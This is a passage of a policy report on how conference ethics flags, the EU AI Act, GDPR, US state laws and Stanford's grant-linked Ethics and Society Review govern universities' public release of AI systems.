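In 2021, NeurIPS reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, about 3%, for ethical concerns. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) report in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* that in 97% of these cases, only one of the paper's reviewers flagged it. That reviewer may have noticed a problem the others missed, or may have been mistaken.

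An experiment that NeurIPS ran that year for another purpose helps to show how much depended on luck. To measure how arbitrary its decisions were, the conference picked 10% of its submissions at random and gave each to two committees that didn't know about each other. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that 882 of these papers were still under review when the first reviews came back. One set of committees flagged 23 of them for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists.

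Both sets of committees flagged the same three papers. Random flagging would be expected to produce an overlap of fewer than one, so the flags did contain some information. But they were less consistent than the conference's decisions about which papers to accept, which were themselves erratic. One committee would have rejected about half the papers that the other accepted, while one set of committees did not flag 20 of the 23 papers flagged by the other. Rare problems are harder to agree on than common ones, and an overlap of three papers is too small for a precise estimate. Even so, a release that worried a reviewer could easily have gone to a committee that did not flag it.

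The ethics reviewers often disagreed too. Among flagged papers with two ethics reviews, both reviewers found no ethical issue in about 35% of cases and disagreed in about 26%, based on percentages from Bengio and colleagues. Some ordinary reviewers had used the flag to complain about badly presented results. The chairs also searched submissions for the names of withdrawn datasets and for work on surveillance or on generating faces and voices, and found papers that nobody had flagged. They recommended a systematic search in future years, which would at least treat similar papers alike.

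Reviewers raised more flags the following year, but many didn't specify a concern. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) report in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* that reviewers flagged 419 papers in the main track but marked no category of concern on 115. The ethics chairs had to check those 115 by hand and found no apparent problem in 103. At least 103 of the 419 flags, or just under a quarter, were false alarms. A table that NeurIPS published a year later gives 362 flagged papers for 2022, 80 of them with no category, and doesn't explain the difference.

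According to the same table, reviewers flagged 25% of papers in the separate datasets and benchmarks track in 2022, compared with 3.5% in the main track. Luccioni and colleagues count 81 flagged papers in the datasets track, fewer than the table does, and report that 50 of them had no apparent ethical problem. Of the other 31, the chairs considered 25 serious and another four severe enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance. This track probably provides the closest measure of releases in these statistics, since its authors usually publish something for others to download. Checking a dataset for people's names is easier than predicting what strangers will do with a new method.

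In 2023 reviewers flagged 502 papers (3.77% of submissions) across both tracks, down from 4.37% the year before. NeurIPS (2023) took the drop as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. That may be true, but the conference had also started requiring main-track reviewers to name a specific area of concern, which would discourage careless flags. Excluding the 80 flags in 2022 that named no area, the main track's rate rose from about 2.7% to 3.2%. The figures can't show whether authors behaved better.

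Language conferences have had similar trouble. Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024), in *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, complain that reviewers gave no justification for a "huge majority" of flagged papers, or wrote something like "None". They now ask reviewers to explain each flag, and they warn against flagging a paper just because it concerns medicine, law or education. Ethics chairs check the flags before assigning a reviewer, and ACL says about 4% of all submissions have had a full ethics review.

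### What authors do after a flag

*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, September 2026) was the first study to follow papers beyond the conference where reviewers had flagged them for ethics concerns. The researchers wanted to know whether authors changed their research after a flag or only how they described it.

The four researchers used ICLR because it publishes all its submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers. They collected 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026 and found 2,498 that a reviewer had flagged. The yearly number rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026, though submissions to ICLR also grew a lot. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were withdrawn or rejected, and the team searched a large index of academic work for later versions of these. The search found 601 likely matches. Because authors often change a paper's title, abstract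 or even list of authors, the researchers read each pair and kept the 446 that were clearly the same project.

For each of these, they found the reviewer's concern and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. They separated changes in wording from changes in methods, such as the data or tests, and in procedures, such as consent, access or release.

| What changed in the later version | Papers |
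|---|---|
| Nothing observable about the concern | 217 |
| Mainly how the authors described or discussed it | 153 |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 |
| Mainly procedures | 14 |
| Mainly methods | 5 |

In 370 of the 446 papers, or 83%, the authors changed neither the methods nor the procedures that had caused concern. In the other 17%, they made changes such as removing people's names, adding safety tests, obtaining consent or ethics board review, and changing how others could get the data. The published categories don't separate releases from other procedures, so it isn't clear how many authors changed how they released something.

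The team then read the complete review histories of 25 papers. While reviewers could still raise their scores, authors often conceded points in their replies and promised changes, then left those changes out of the next version. In most cases, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, and the others were discussing technical matters.

Nishi and colleagues also invited an author of each of the 25 papers to an interview, and three agreed. One said that reviews were "mostly to filter out papers" and that the revisions had mainly added tables and metrics. Another accepted some criticisms as fair but regarded peer review as "really about an editorial process", although that author's team had cut the disputed material, rewritten the introduction and recruited 5,000 people for another round of annotation. The third had rewritten the abstract and introduction, left the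 methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared review to a coin flip. Three people can't represent the field, and those who agree to discuss an ethics flag may be unusual, but their accounts fit what Nishi and colleagues saw in the papers.

The 83% figure may understate how effective ethics flags are, because many flags are mistaken and the study doesn't appear to separate these from sound ones. At NeurIPS in 2021, both ethics reviewers found no issue in about 35% of the papers they reviewed. If the same share of ICLR's flags were baseless and none of those led to a change, then authors changed their methods or procedures in about 26% of the cases where there was something to fix, which is still low. Some of the 153 changes in wording may also have been what the reviewer wanted. Bengio and colleagues report that in many cases ethics reviewers only asked authors to discuss a problem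 in the paper.

The study also leaves out two groups in which flags may have had more effect. Authors who abandoned a project because of a flag would have no later version to find, as Nishi and colleagues acknowledge. And the study excludes about 640 flagged papers that ICLR accepted, whose authors had the best reason to keep their promises. But the team had no comparison group of unflagged papers, and authors change their methods between submissions for many reasons, so some of the 17% would probably have made the same changes without a flag.

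None of these objections shows that a flag reliably changes a project. They suggest that a flag can work while the conference still has something the authors want, and that the conference often loses its influence once it rejects the paper.

### Too late for most releases

Conference review comes after nearly all the important decisions. By the time reviewers see a paper, its authors have collected the data, trained the model and run the experiments, and may have put the system online. NeurIPS doesn't penalise authors who post their paper publicly before review, and many post code, weights or a demo with it. The handbook warns against "aggressive advertising" of a paper under review, but it does so to keep reviewers from learning who wrote the paper.

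The 2021 conference took four months to reach a decision after submissions closed on May 28, and ethics reviewers couldn't begin until the first reviews were in. Alpaca's demo lasted eight days. If the Stanford team had submitted a paper on the day it opened the demo, then by the time an ethics reviewer assessed the filter, the team would have given up on it and thousands of people would have copied the code. A conference can withdraw a paper years later, but that doesn't retrieve weights that have already been released.

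Many releases never become conference papers. The Alpaca team announced its chatbot on a web page. The researchers behind the Reddit experiment decided not to publish, so they avoided reviewers' questions, but this didn't help the people they had deceived. A student can post a model without writing anything about it. Cranor and colleagues point out that preprint sites, where researchers post papers before or instead of formal publication, lack the oversight that conferences provide. They describe responsible research practice on these sites as "a work in progress" and don't propose a solution.

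A lab can also add the riskiest part after the review. A paper accepted in September might describe a model that only the authors have used, and the lab could open the model to the public in December with a new interface and no login. The NeurIPS procedure doesn't require the authors to tell the conference.

Rejected papers present a different problem, because the authors can submit them elsewhere. The next reviewers may not notice the concern, and they are unlikely to learn that earlier reviewers raised it. NeurIPS tells its reviewers not to look for earlier reviews of a paper, since these could reveal the authors' identities. This rule makes reviewing fairer, but it also lets a careless team start over at each conference.

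Nishi and colleagues propose that authors confidentially tell the next conference about earlier ethics flags and whether they changed the research or dispute the concern. An independent ethics reviewer could then look at the problem without showing the old review to the people deciding on the paper. This seems worth trying and would take little effort, but it depends on authors being honest and could burden those whose earlier flags were baseless. It also does nothing about a team that stops submitting to conferences after a rejection and puts its system online.

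They also want conferences to review ethics before the full paper is written, while authors can still change how they collect data and design experiments. That would address the timing more directly, but conferences already struggle to review finished papers, and many teams don't decide where to submit until the work is nearly done. A university or funder usually knows about a project sooner, and Stanford's Ethics and Society Review already reviews projects when researchers apply for grants.

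### Why conferences are still worth having

Conferences reach some researchers whose work no ethics board reviews. Some work at companies or in countries where access to a board is limited, which Luccioni and colleagues give as the reason NeurIPS didn't require IRB approval for work that raised concerns about data and consent. Everyone who submits a paper to NeurIPS has to answer the same checklist question about safeguards, whatever their employer's rules.

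Conferences also have reviewers who understand the work. NeurIPS recruited 105 ethics reviewers in 2021, many from outside machine learning, and could match them to papers about privacy, discrimination or law. Few universities could assemble such a group for their own releases. The Linux patches study offers some evidence that this expertise matters. Minnesota's IRB did not recognise the problem with the study, but the IEEE security conference's committee did, though only after the conference had accepted the paper.

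Rules that start at one conference can spread through the field. ACL Rolling Review and ICML both borrowed from the NeurIPS checklist, and Luccioni and colleagues say Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford have cited the NeurIPS process as one reason for their own internal reviews. A student who meets the same questions at several conferences may start to consider them before building the next system. It is hard to measure how often this happens. The resubmission study isn't encouraging, but it looked at responses to individual flags rather than habits that develop over a career.

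Publishing the answers may also help, because anyone who downloads a model can then compare what its makers promised with what they released, though this works only if someone checks. NeurIPS publishes the checklist with each accepted paper, and ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced the same policy for EMNLP, a major language technology conference, and later ACL conferences.

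Conferences have the most influence when they make acceptance conditional. In 2021 NeurIPS accepted eight papers on condition that the authors made specific changes to address ethical problems, and all eight eventually appeared at the conference. The chairs rejected one other paper because they didn't think its authors could make the necessary changes in time. These were very few of the more than 9,000 papers. But a conference could use the same power to require a working filter or restricted access before it publishes a paper about a high-risk model, provided the authors haven't already released the model.

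## What does the law require of a university that releases an AI system?

A law, unlike a conference's rules, can apply to an AI system for as long as people use it. Several AI laws exempt research, but these exemptions mostly cover work inside the lab, and a university can lose them as soon as it opens a system to the public. The university's duties then depend on where the users are, whether the research team stores their conversations, and what the system is for.

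### The research exclusions in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act bans a few uses of AI, attaches heavy duties to a list of "high-risk" uses, and requires most chatbots to disclose that they are machines. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the changes in the text. A university outside Europe can fall under the Act if it supplies a system to the EU market or if people in the EU use the system's output. Most of the duties fall on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a system and supplies it under their own name, even free of charge.

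The Act has two exclusions for research. One covers systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A model that a lab uses only to study how neural networks learn grammar would qualify. A homework chatbot that helps children and also produces data for a paper probably wouldn't, because it has a second purpose.

The other exclusion covers research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or goes into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. Recital 25, an explanatory passage in the AI Act, confirms that for product-oriented research the exclusion ends at release.

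It is unclear how the two exclusions apply together when an experiment takes place in public. If a team repeated the University of Zurich's Reddit experiment today, it could argue that the Act's disclosure rule didn't apply because it had built its AI accounts solely for research. A regulator could reply that arguing with strangers on a live forum is a real-world test. The wording of the first exclusion favours the researchers, which is odd for a law that otherwise requires chatbots to be identified as AI. Under Recital 25, research should follow recognised ethical standards, but a recital can't create a duty by itself.

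Whether a free university demo is on "the market" is also debatable. The Act's definition requires supply "in the course of a commercial activity", though the supplier need not charge. Under the EU's general guide to product rules, whether an activity is commercial depends on the case, and a nonprofit can act commercially. The Act also covers "putting into service", which has no commercial condition and includes a provider's own use of its system in the EU. A European university that runs a public chatbot under its own name should therefore assume that the Act applies. An American university with an unsponsored demo has a better argument that the Act doesn't apply.

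### What a university owes after release

For most chatbots, the provider's main duty is to make sure users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. Neither duty would have improved Ask Delphi's verdicts, since its visitors already knew they were consulting a machine.

High-risk systems face much stricter rules on testing, documentation and human oversight. These systems include software for marking students' work, choosing job applicants and prioritising emergency patients, all of which university labs build.

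The Act exempts systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to disclosure rules. An open-source chatbot therefore still has to tell users that it is an AI.

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Their providers must write technical documentation, give information to developers who build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers can skip the documentation and the information for developers if they publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary. A team that gives its weights only to approved researchers can lose this exemption, even though restricting access is more careful.

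Few universities will have the additional duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when a model's training used more than 10^25 operations. Most labs that adapt someone else's model will also avoid a provider's duties, because guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025 generally treat a lab as the provider of a new model only if its changes used more than a third of the original training compute. Alpaca's three hours of training would have been far below that threshold.

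A July 2026 change to the Act addresses a harm from open weights. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned supplying systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the ban covers systems built to produce such material and systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce it if the provider hasn't taken reasonable measures to prevent it. Those measures should also account for users bypassing them "without significant technical modification". A filter that users can disable with a small edit, like the one released with Stable Diffusion, would probably fail this test. The recitals do allow for how a provider distributes its system, for example as an open-source release.

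The July amendments also delayed the high-risk rules, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The amendments did not delay the duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* confirms.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The original bans |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; models already on the market have until August 2, 2027 |
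| August 2, 2026 | Chatbot disclosure, deepfake labels, and marking of output from new systems |
| December 2, 2026 | The ban on intimate images and abuse material; marking of output from systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses, such as marking students' work |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

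### Keeping users' conversations

The AI Act leaves European data protection law in place. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about anyone who can be identified, and it applies to a university outside the EU that offers a service to people there. A website that Europeans can reach isn't enough on its own to count as offering them a service, but a German version would suggest that the university wants German users.

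The GDPR covers users' chats as soon as the university stores them, whereas the Common Rule covers them only if an investigator studies them. Under the GDPR, the university needs a legal basis, such as consent or a public-interest task, and must tell users what it keeps, why and for how long. It must secure the logs, answer requests for access or deletion, and have a contract with any company that processes the chats on its behalf. It must also report most data breaches to the regulator within 72 hours. Keeping health information requires a further justification, often explicit consent, and collecting it on a large scale usually requires a written impact assessment before the project starts.

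EU data protection law relaxes some rules for researchers, who may reuse data for research, keep it longer, and refuse a deletion request that would seriously damage the study. In April 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, adopted draft guidelines on what counts as research (Baker Botts, *EDPB Issues Draft Guidelines for Use of Personal Data for Scientific Research*, 2026). The draft lists six factors, including a methodical approach, independence and adherence to ethical standards, according to *Aligning U.S. IRBs with Emerging EU AI Research Standards* (2026), a commentary for American ethics boards. The draft also treats ethics committee review as one sign of genuine research. A demo that a lab opened to publicise a model, with no study plan, would fit these factors poorly.

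Publishing a model's weights makes it harder to delete personal data. The European Data Protection Board stated in a December 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. If a lab trains a model on its users' chats and the published model can reproduce them, the lab may be distributing personal data in a file it can't take back.

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, covers healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, so it may apply to a university hospital's chatbot but usually not to a computer science lab's. California's main privacy law covers for-profit businesses. Washington State's health data law has no general exemption for nonprofits, and it requires consent to collect more health data than the service needs.

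### Do the EU's research guidelines add anything?

The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (May 2026 version) are not binding. They recommend that researchers disclose substantial use of generative AI and keep other people's personal data out of external tools unless those people have consented and the researchers have a clear purpose. They also recommend that universities track how their staff use AI, guard against misuse and, where possible, run their own tools.

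These guidelines cover the use of AI to do research. They make researchers accountable for the "wider societal impacts" of their work, but they contain no recommendation on opening a system to the public and, as the American commentary points out, do not address ethics committees. In October 2026 the Commission replaced them with a fourth version. The European Commission's *ERA Living Guidelines on the responsible use of Generative AI in research* (2026) describes this version as the most extensive revision so far, but it is still a guide to using generative AI in research.

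### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report when they release such a model and notify the state of serious safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework.

The law has no academic exemption, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes. Stanford's revenue is well above $500 million, but it is outside the law because it uses too little computing. The computing threshold is roughly 2,000 times what Meta used to train the LLaMA model behind Alpaca. However, California's count includes the original training run as well as later changes, so a lab that fine-tunes a very large open model should ask its lawyers whether that makes it a "frontier developer".

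New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The act exempts accredited colleges and universities "in New York state", but only "to the extent" that they are doing academic research on AI models (New York State Senate, 2026, *Section 1426 Exceptions*). The exemption might not cover a public chatbot that Columbia ran as a service, and it doesn't mention universities in other states. These limits will rarely matter, because the act's main duties apply only to developers above the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million, according to the encyclopedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

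The companion chatbot laws are more likely to affect a university because they have no size threshold. New York's law, in force since November 2025, covers systems that simulate a lasting human relationship by remembering users, asking unprompted questions about their feelings and discussing personal matters. Operators must regularly remind users that they aren't talking to a person and have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's "social needs" and sustain a relationship over time. It also requires a suicide-prevention protocol, adds protections for children and lets injured users sue.

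California exempts bots used only for internal research, but that wouldn't cover a bot on a lab's public website. Neither law has a general exemption for universities, though a public university might argue that it isn't one of the "persons" the law regulates. A tool for summarising papers would fall outside both laws, but a chatbot for lonely students probably wouldn't.

Illinois went further in August 2025 by banning anyone from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Offering a chatbot such as Therabot to people in Illinois through an open website could therefore be illegal, even if it did well in a trial.

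### When a health chatbot becomes a medical device

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) infers that intention from what the maker claims and how it presents the product, so a disclaimer such as "this is not medical advice" doesn't by itself exempt the product. A chatbot that tells users which disease their symptoms suggest is probably a device, while one that encourages people to walk more generally isn't. Congress excluded some software that supports doctors' decisions, but only if the doctor can check the reasons for a recommendation, and the exclusion doesn't cover software for patients. The FDA also chooses not to enforce its rules against many low-risk products.

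Researchers can test an unapproved device in a trial under special FDA rules and an ethics board's supervision. Those rules don't let them promote it as safe and effective or open it to everyone once the trial is over.

European law uses a similar test of intended purpose. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs a certificate from an outside body before release, even if the maker offers it only online. From August 2028, a device that needs such a certificate will generally also count as a high-risk system under the AI Act. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where medical device rules already give equivalent protection, so that makers don't have to do the same work twice.

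### Export rules and published weights

US export rules don't apply to most software and technology that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction, which normally includes open weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule to control the weights of the largest models, but it didn't cover published weights. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. The EU's export controls make a similar exception for technology in the public domain.

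Gated access can remove this protection. If a lab gives weights only to approved applicants who promise not to share them, the weights don't count as published under the rules. Universities could still send most of their models to most countries without a licence, but their export control offices would have to check the recipients, which makes this safer form of release more work than posting the file for everyone.

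### One health chatbot in Europe and America

Suppose a private university in California releases a free chatbot in English and German for people with diabetes. It suggests insulin doses, remembers earlier conversations and asks users how they are coping. It runs on a company's model, and the researchers keep the chats for a paper on how patients manage their illness.

| Duty | Source | Status in December 2026 | Office |
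|---|---|---|---|
| Tell users that they are talking to AI | AI Act; companion chatbot laws | In force | Legal counsel |
| Make the generated text detectable | AI Act | In force | Legal counsel, with the model's supplier |
| Justify keeping health data, inform users, assess the risks and appoint an EU representative | GDPR | In force | Data protection |
| Secure the logs and detect breaches | GDPR | In force | IT security |
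| Get approval to study the chats | Common Rule or university policy | In force | Ethics board |
| Publish and follow a suicide protocol | Companion chatbot laws | In force | No obvious office |
| Get the device authorised before release | US and EU device law | In force | No obvious office; perhaps a medical school's regulatory staff |
| Meet the rules for high-risk AI | AI Act | From August 2028 | No obvious office |

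The university could dispute some of these duties by arguing, for example, that a free service isn't commercial under the AI Act or that a diabetes assistant isn't a companion. It would be much harder to argue that software that suggests insulin doses isn't a medical device. Export controls matter little unless the team shares the model's weights with selected partners.

The duties that could prevent the most serious injuries don't clearly belong to any office. The university is still responsible if a doctoral student launches a chatbot without telling anyone, so it needs to assign these duties before that happens.

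The team could avoid most of these requirements by changing the design. If the chatbot only explained published leaflets, kept no information about users between sessions and stored no conversations, the university would mainly have to tell people that they were talking to a machine and mark its output as machine-generated.

### Harms that none of these rules prevent

Several of the harms that an ethics board can pass over also fall outside these laws:

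- Bad advice outside medicine. The AI Act would make a law school tell the tenant that its eviction chatbot is a machine, but not that the chatbot must get her deadline right. The high-risk list covers AI that helps judges, not AI that helps tenants.
- Most misuse of open weights. A fraudster who clones a grandson's voice breaks the law, but the lab that published the tool probably doesn't. Marks on the audio won't help a grandmother on the telephone.
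- Group harm. The GDPR protects the people whose emails a lab trained on, but not the other speakers of their language whom the model can now identify. Screening tenants for private housing isn't on the AI Act's high-risk list either, though discrimination law may restrict the landlord.
- Damage to shared places. No rule here protects a forum whose members stop trusting that they are arguing with people.
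- Effects of scale, such as thousands of job applicants sending nearly identical letters.

Some people harmed by an AI system could sue the university that released it. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software placed on the market after December 9, 2026, let people injured by a defective product seek compensation without proving negligence. The rules exclude open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which describes many university releases. In the United States, courts are still working out when a chatbot counts as a product, and someone who sues for negligence has to show that the university owed them a duty of care.

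## Can review tied to research funding catch problems earlier?

Funders can review a project while it is still a plan, whereas conferences review it after the system is built, and many legal duties begin only when the public can use it. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) has worked at this early stage since 2020. Researchers who win certain grants don't get the money until they have addressed the risks their project poses to society.

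The idea grew out of a rejected grant application. In an email about the application, Debra Satz, a philosopher and dean at Stanford, pointed out that IRBs deal with risks to human subjects, not to human society. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist on the same application, recalls in the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Q&A* that he kept thinking about the remark and eventually turned it into a plan to attach a review to grants. Satz, the political scientist Margaret Levi and the bioethicist David Magnus joined him. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which funds AI research across the university, agreed to try it.

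### From application to payment

A team that wants a grant from HAI adds a statement of about one page to its proposal. The instructions, in Stanford's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, suggest that for each risk the team describe what could go wrong, name a principle that researchers in the field should follow to prevent it, and explain how the project will apply it. For example, an employer might use a new kind of sensor to watch its staff. The principle could be that people control what a sensor records about them, and the team could commit to software that keeps all the data on the user's own device.

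Under the instructions, applicants should think about what happens when the research "leaves the lab" and omit risks to study participants, because the IRB handles those.

HAI first judges the proposals on their merits and sends the ESR panel only those it wants to fund, so the panel doesn't spend time on proposals that would be turned down anyway. Most panelists are faculty, from fields such as computer science, medicine, history and philosophy. In the first year, two members read each proposal. They can clear it, send written comments or ask for a conversation.

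The panel's comments often concern promises that are too vague. Stanford HAI (2024), a letter from the ESR's organisers to the National Science Foundation (NSF), gives the example of a tool that helps doctors make decisions. The researchers worry that doctors will trust it too much, so they promise it will support doctors' judgement, not replace it. The panel might ask which design features would make that true. The team replies in writing and can make new commitments. According to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, this exchange takes one to two weeks.

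The panel then sends HAI a recommendation, and HAI releases the money. If the panel and the researchers can't agree, HAI's executive leadership decides, so the panel has less formal power than an IRB, whose rejection university officials can't overrule. Its organisers prefer to call it a coach, and Levi said in Stanford HAI's *A New Approach To Mitigating AI's Negative Impact* (2021) that the decisions are ultimately up to the researcher. That slightly understates the pressure on researchers, who have good reason to agree with the panel while HAI holds their money. The panel can also tell HAI that a project's benefits don't outweigh its risks.

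### Why the founders chose grants

Bernstein called internal funding the "one point of leverage" the group had. Most AI projects need money but not an IRB's approval. A condition on grants also reaches researchers who would never attend a voluntary ethics workshop, and it reaches them early, when they can change the design by editing a proposal rather than rebuilding a system.

Stanford also needed no new law to do this, because HAI can attach conditions to its own grants. Any other university that funds its researchers could do the same.

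### The first year

Bernstein and colleagues evaluated the ESR's first year, in which it reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. The panel sent back all six large-grant proposals at least once and 29% of the seed proposals, for a total of 16 projects, or about 40%. In 80% of the projects it sent back, the panel identified risks the researchers hadn't mentioned. HAI eventually funded all 41.

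One of the 16 was a plan by the engineer Sarah Billington for buildings that sense how their occupants are feeling and adjust to them. Her team had already thought about privacy, but the panel asked what a future employer in the building might do with the sensors, which the team hadn't fully considered. The researchers began looking at new ways to combine and anonymise the data, and extended their research to ask how people want a building to use information about them. Magnus described a similar gap in a project on wearable robotic devices, whose researchers had handled the risks to participants very well but had not considered the privacy problems of wearing the devices outside the laboratory.

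The organisers also surveyed researchers on the seed grants and got responses from 23 projects, or 66%. Of the respondents, 58% felt that the ESR had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. *Ethics and society review*, the published version of the evaluation, appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in December 2021. It gives the same percentages and adds wide margins of error, 37% to 77% for influence and 87% to 100% for willingness. Those margins are consistent with a survey of 26 people, 15 of whom reported an influence.

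Of the survey respondents whose proposals the panel had sent back, 67% reported an influence. The Stanford Daily applied this figure to all 16 projects, but six of those were large grants, which the survey didn't cover, so the 67% must come from a smaller group. The figure also implies that roughly half of the researchers whom the panel cleared at once felt some influence. Writing the statement may have been enough to influence them, or they may have said so out of politeness.

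### How much does the survey prove?

Respondents had good reasons to be polite, since the people questioning them had designed the ESR and they had just received money through it and might well apply again. If nobody on the projects that didn't respond felt any influence, the share would drop from 58% to about 38%.

"Influenced the design" could also mean almost anything. The ESR's instructions include examples of commitments that would change a product, such as keeping data on the user's device. They also include using the "bully pulpit" of a Stanford position to argue for privacy in papers and talks. Billington did this after the panel suggested it. Such advocacy may do some good, but it doesn't make the sensors people use any safer.

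The panel raised new risks in 80% of the projects it sent back. This is somewhat stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the researchers' opinions. But a panel whose job is to find risks will usually find some, and the figure doesn't separate important risks from minor ones.

The evaluation had no comparison group. Researchers often revise their plans after winning a grant, and some of the 15 might have made the same changes without the ESR. The results also come from a single university, and from an institute whose stated purpose is human-centred AI, so its applicants may be more receptive to review than those at an ordinary computer science department.

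Nobody has measured whether the ESR prevented any harm, and this would be very hard with a few dozen projects a year. It would be much easier to find out whether researchers keep their promises. Nishi and colleagues did something like this for conferences when they compared papers before and after an ethics flag. A similar study could check the commitments in old ESR statements against the papers, code and websites that followed. The organisers already classify the mitigation strategies in every proposal, so they have half of the data.

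### Which risks come up

By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, for grants worth more than $67 million. The organisers read through each proposal and the panel's comments on it, and recorded the kinds of risk that came up. Stanford HAI reports these shares for the projects that HAI funded:

| Risk | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| Bias in data or results | 80% |
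| Deliberate misuse | 61% |
| Making existing inequities worse | 60% |
| Loss of privacy | 45% |
| Errors by the tool or model | 34% |
| Leaving affected communities out of the design | 26% |
| Users misapplying or misreading the tool | 23% |

These counts measure concerns rather than problems that occurred, but they show that the ESR covers issues an IRB can leave out. For a planned tool to diagnose certain cancers, the review covered the possibility that insurers might use it to deny claims. An IRB would probably exclude that as a long-range effect.

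Errors come surprisingly low on the list, given that they were most of the problem with Ask Delphi and Alpaca's demo. Perhaps errors are hard to discuss before the system exists. A panel can tell from a proposal that a model for teachers might neglect struggling students, but it would need a working system to discover that adding a cheerful phrase makes a model approve of genocide.

### A tool for predicting toxicity

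Deliberate misuse is easier to foresee from a plan, and the organisers' best example is a project to predict whether new chemicals are toxic. Such a tool lets chemists discard dangerous compounds before anyone makes them, but the same predictions could help someone choose the most toxic ones. In 2022 scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, showed how serious this could be when they reversed the aim of their own drug-discovery software. In under six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that it scored as highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX.

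The Stanford researchers noticed the danger themselves while working through the example risks in the ESR's template. They committed to publicising the tool's proper uses and setting up a way to monitor its use. The panel thought this wasn't enough for a tool so attractive to malicious users and encouraged them to do more. The researchers then consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. They went back to the ESR for help, though they didn't have to, and their request led the ESR to develop a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine.

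This is a good result for a one-page form. The template prompted researchers to see a risk, and the panel recognised that the researchers' first answer was weak. An IRB would probably have had no reason to look at the project, since predicting the toxicity of chemicals needn't involve human subjects.

The letter to the NSF doesn't describe what the team finally released, though, and whether the safeguards would work depends on that. The researchers could monitor a hosted demo but not published weights, and advice about proper uses would deter only people who meant no harm. For a project like this, the most useful commitment would be about how the system is released, but the ESR doesn't specifically ask for one in its instructions.

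### From the grant to the release

A grant can come long before a release. For Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, proposals were due on August 18, 2026, with decisions in November and funding for one year. A team that finishes in late 2027 might put its system online with a paper in 2028, almost two years after the panel read its statement. By then the team may have switched to a different model, or decided to publish the weights of a system it had planned to host.

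The call for proposals doesn't require the team to tell the panel about such changes. Researchers must send HAI a final report within 30 days of the project's end, covering their findings, impact, future plans and publications. The call doesn't require them to report whether they kept the commitments in their ESR statement, but HAI could add a line requiring this.

HAI's larger Hoffman-Yee grants offer a better opportunity for review. Stanford HAI's *2026 Hoffman-Yee Grant* promises winning teams up to $500,000 for the first year and lets them compete for up to $2 million more over the next two. This second round requires a progress report and an interview. At that point, HAI would still control money the researchers want, and the researchers would know much more about what they were building. The published criteria for the second round don't mention the ESR.

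Many releases never reach the ESR. HAI expected to award about 25 seed grants and six to eight Hoffman-Yee grants in 2026, so the ESR would review at most about 33 new projects from these two programmes. Researchers with money from a federal agency or a company don't have to take part unless that funder takes part too. Only faculty can lead a team, though students can join one.

Review tied to funding can miss projects as cheap as Alpaca. A lab can usually find $600 without applying for anything, so such a project need never reach the ESR, even at Stanford.

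Researchers can ask for a review when none is required. The Stanford Daily reported that the ESR had received such requests for projects outside the grant process, and that a design course had students go through a mock review. But the researchers who ask are likely to be the careful ones, and tying review to funding was supposed to reach those who wouldn't ask. Levi acknowledged in 2021 that new risks can appear during a project, and said the group was considering ways to help researchers who discovered them.

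### Europe's version has a contract

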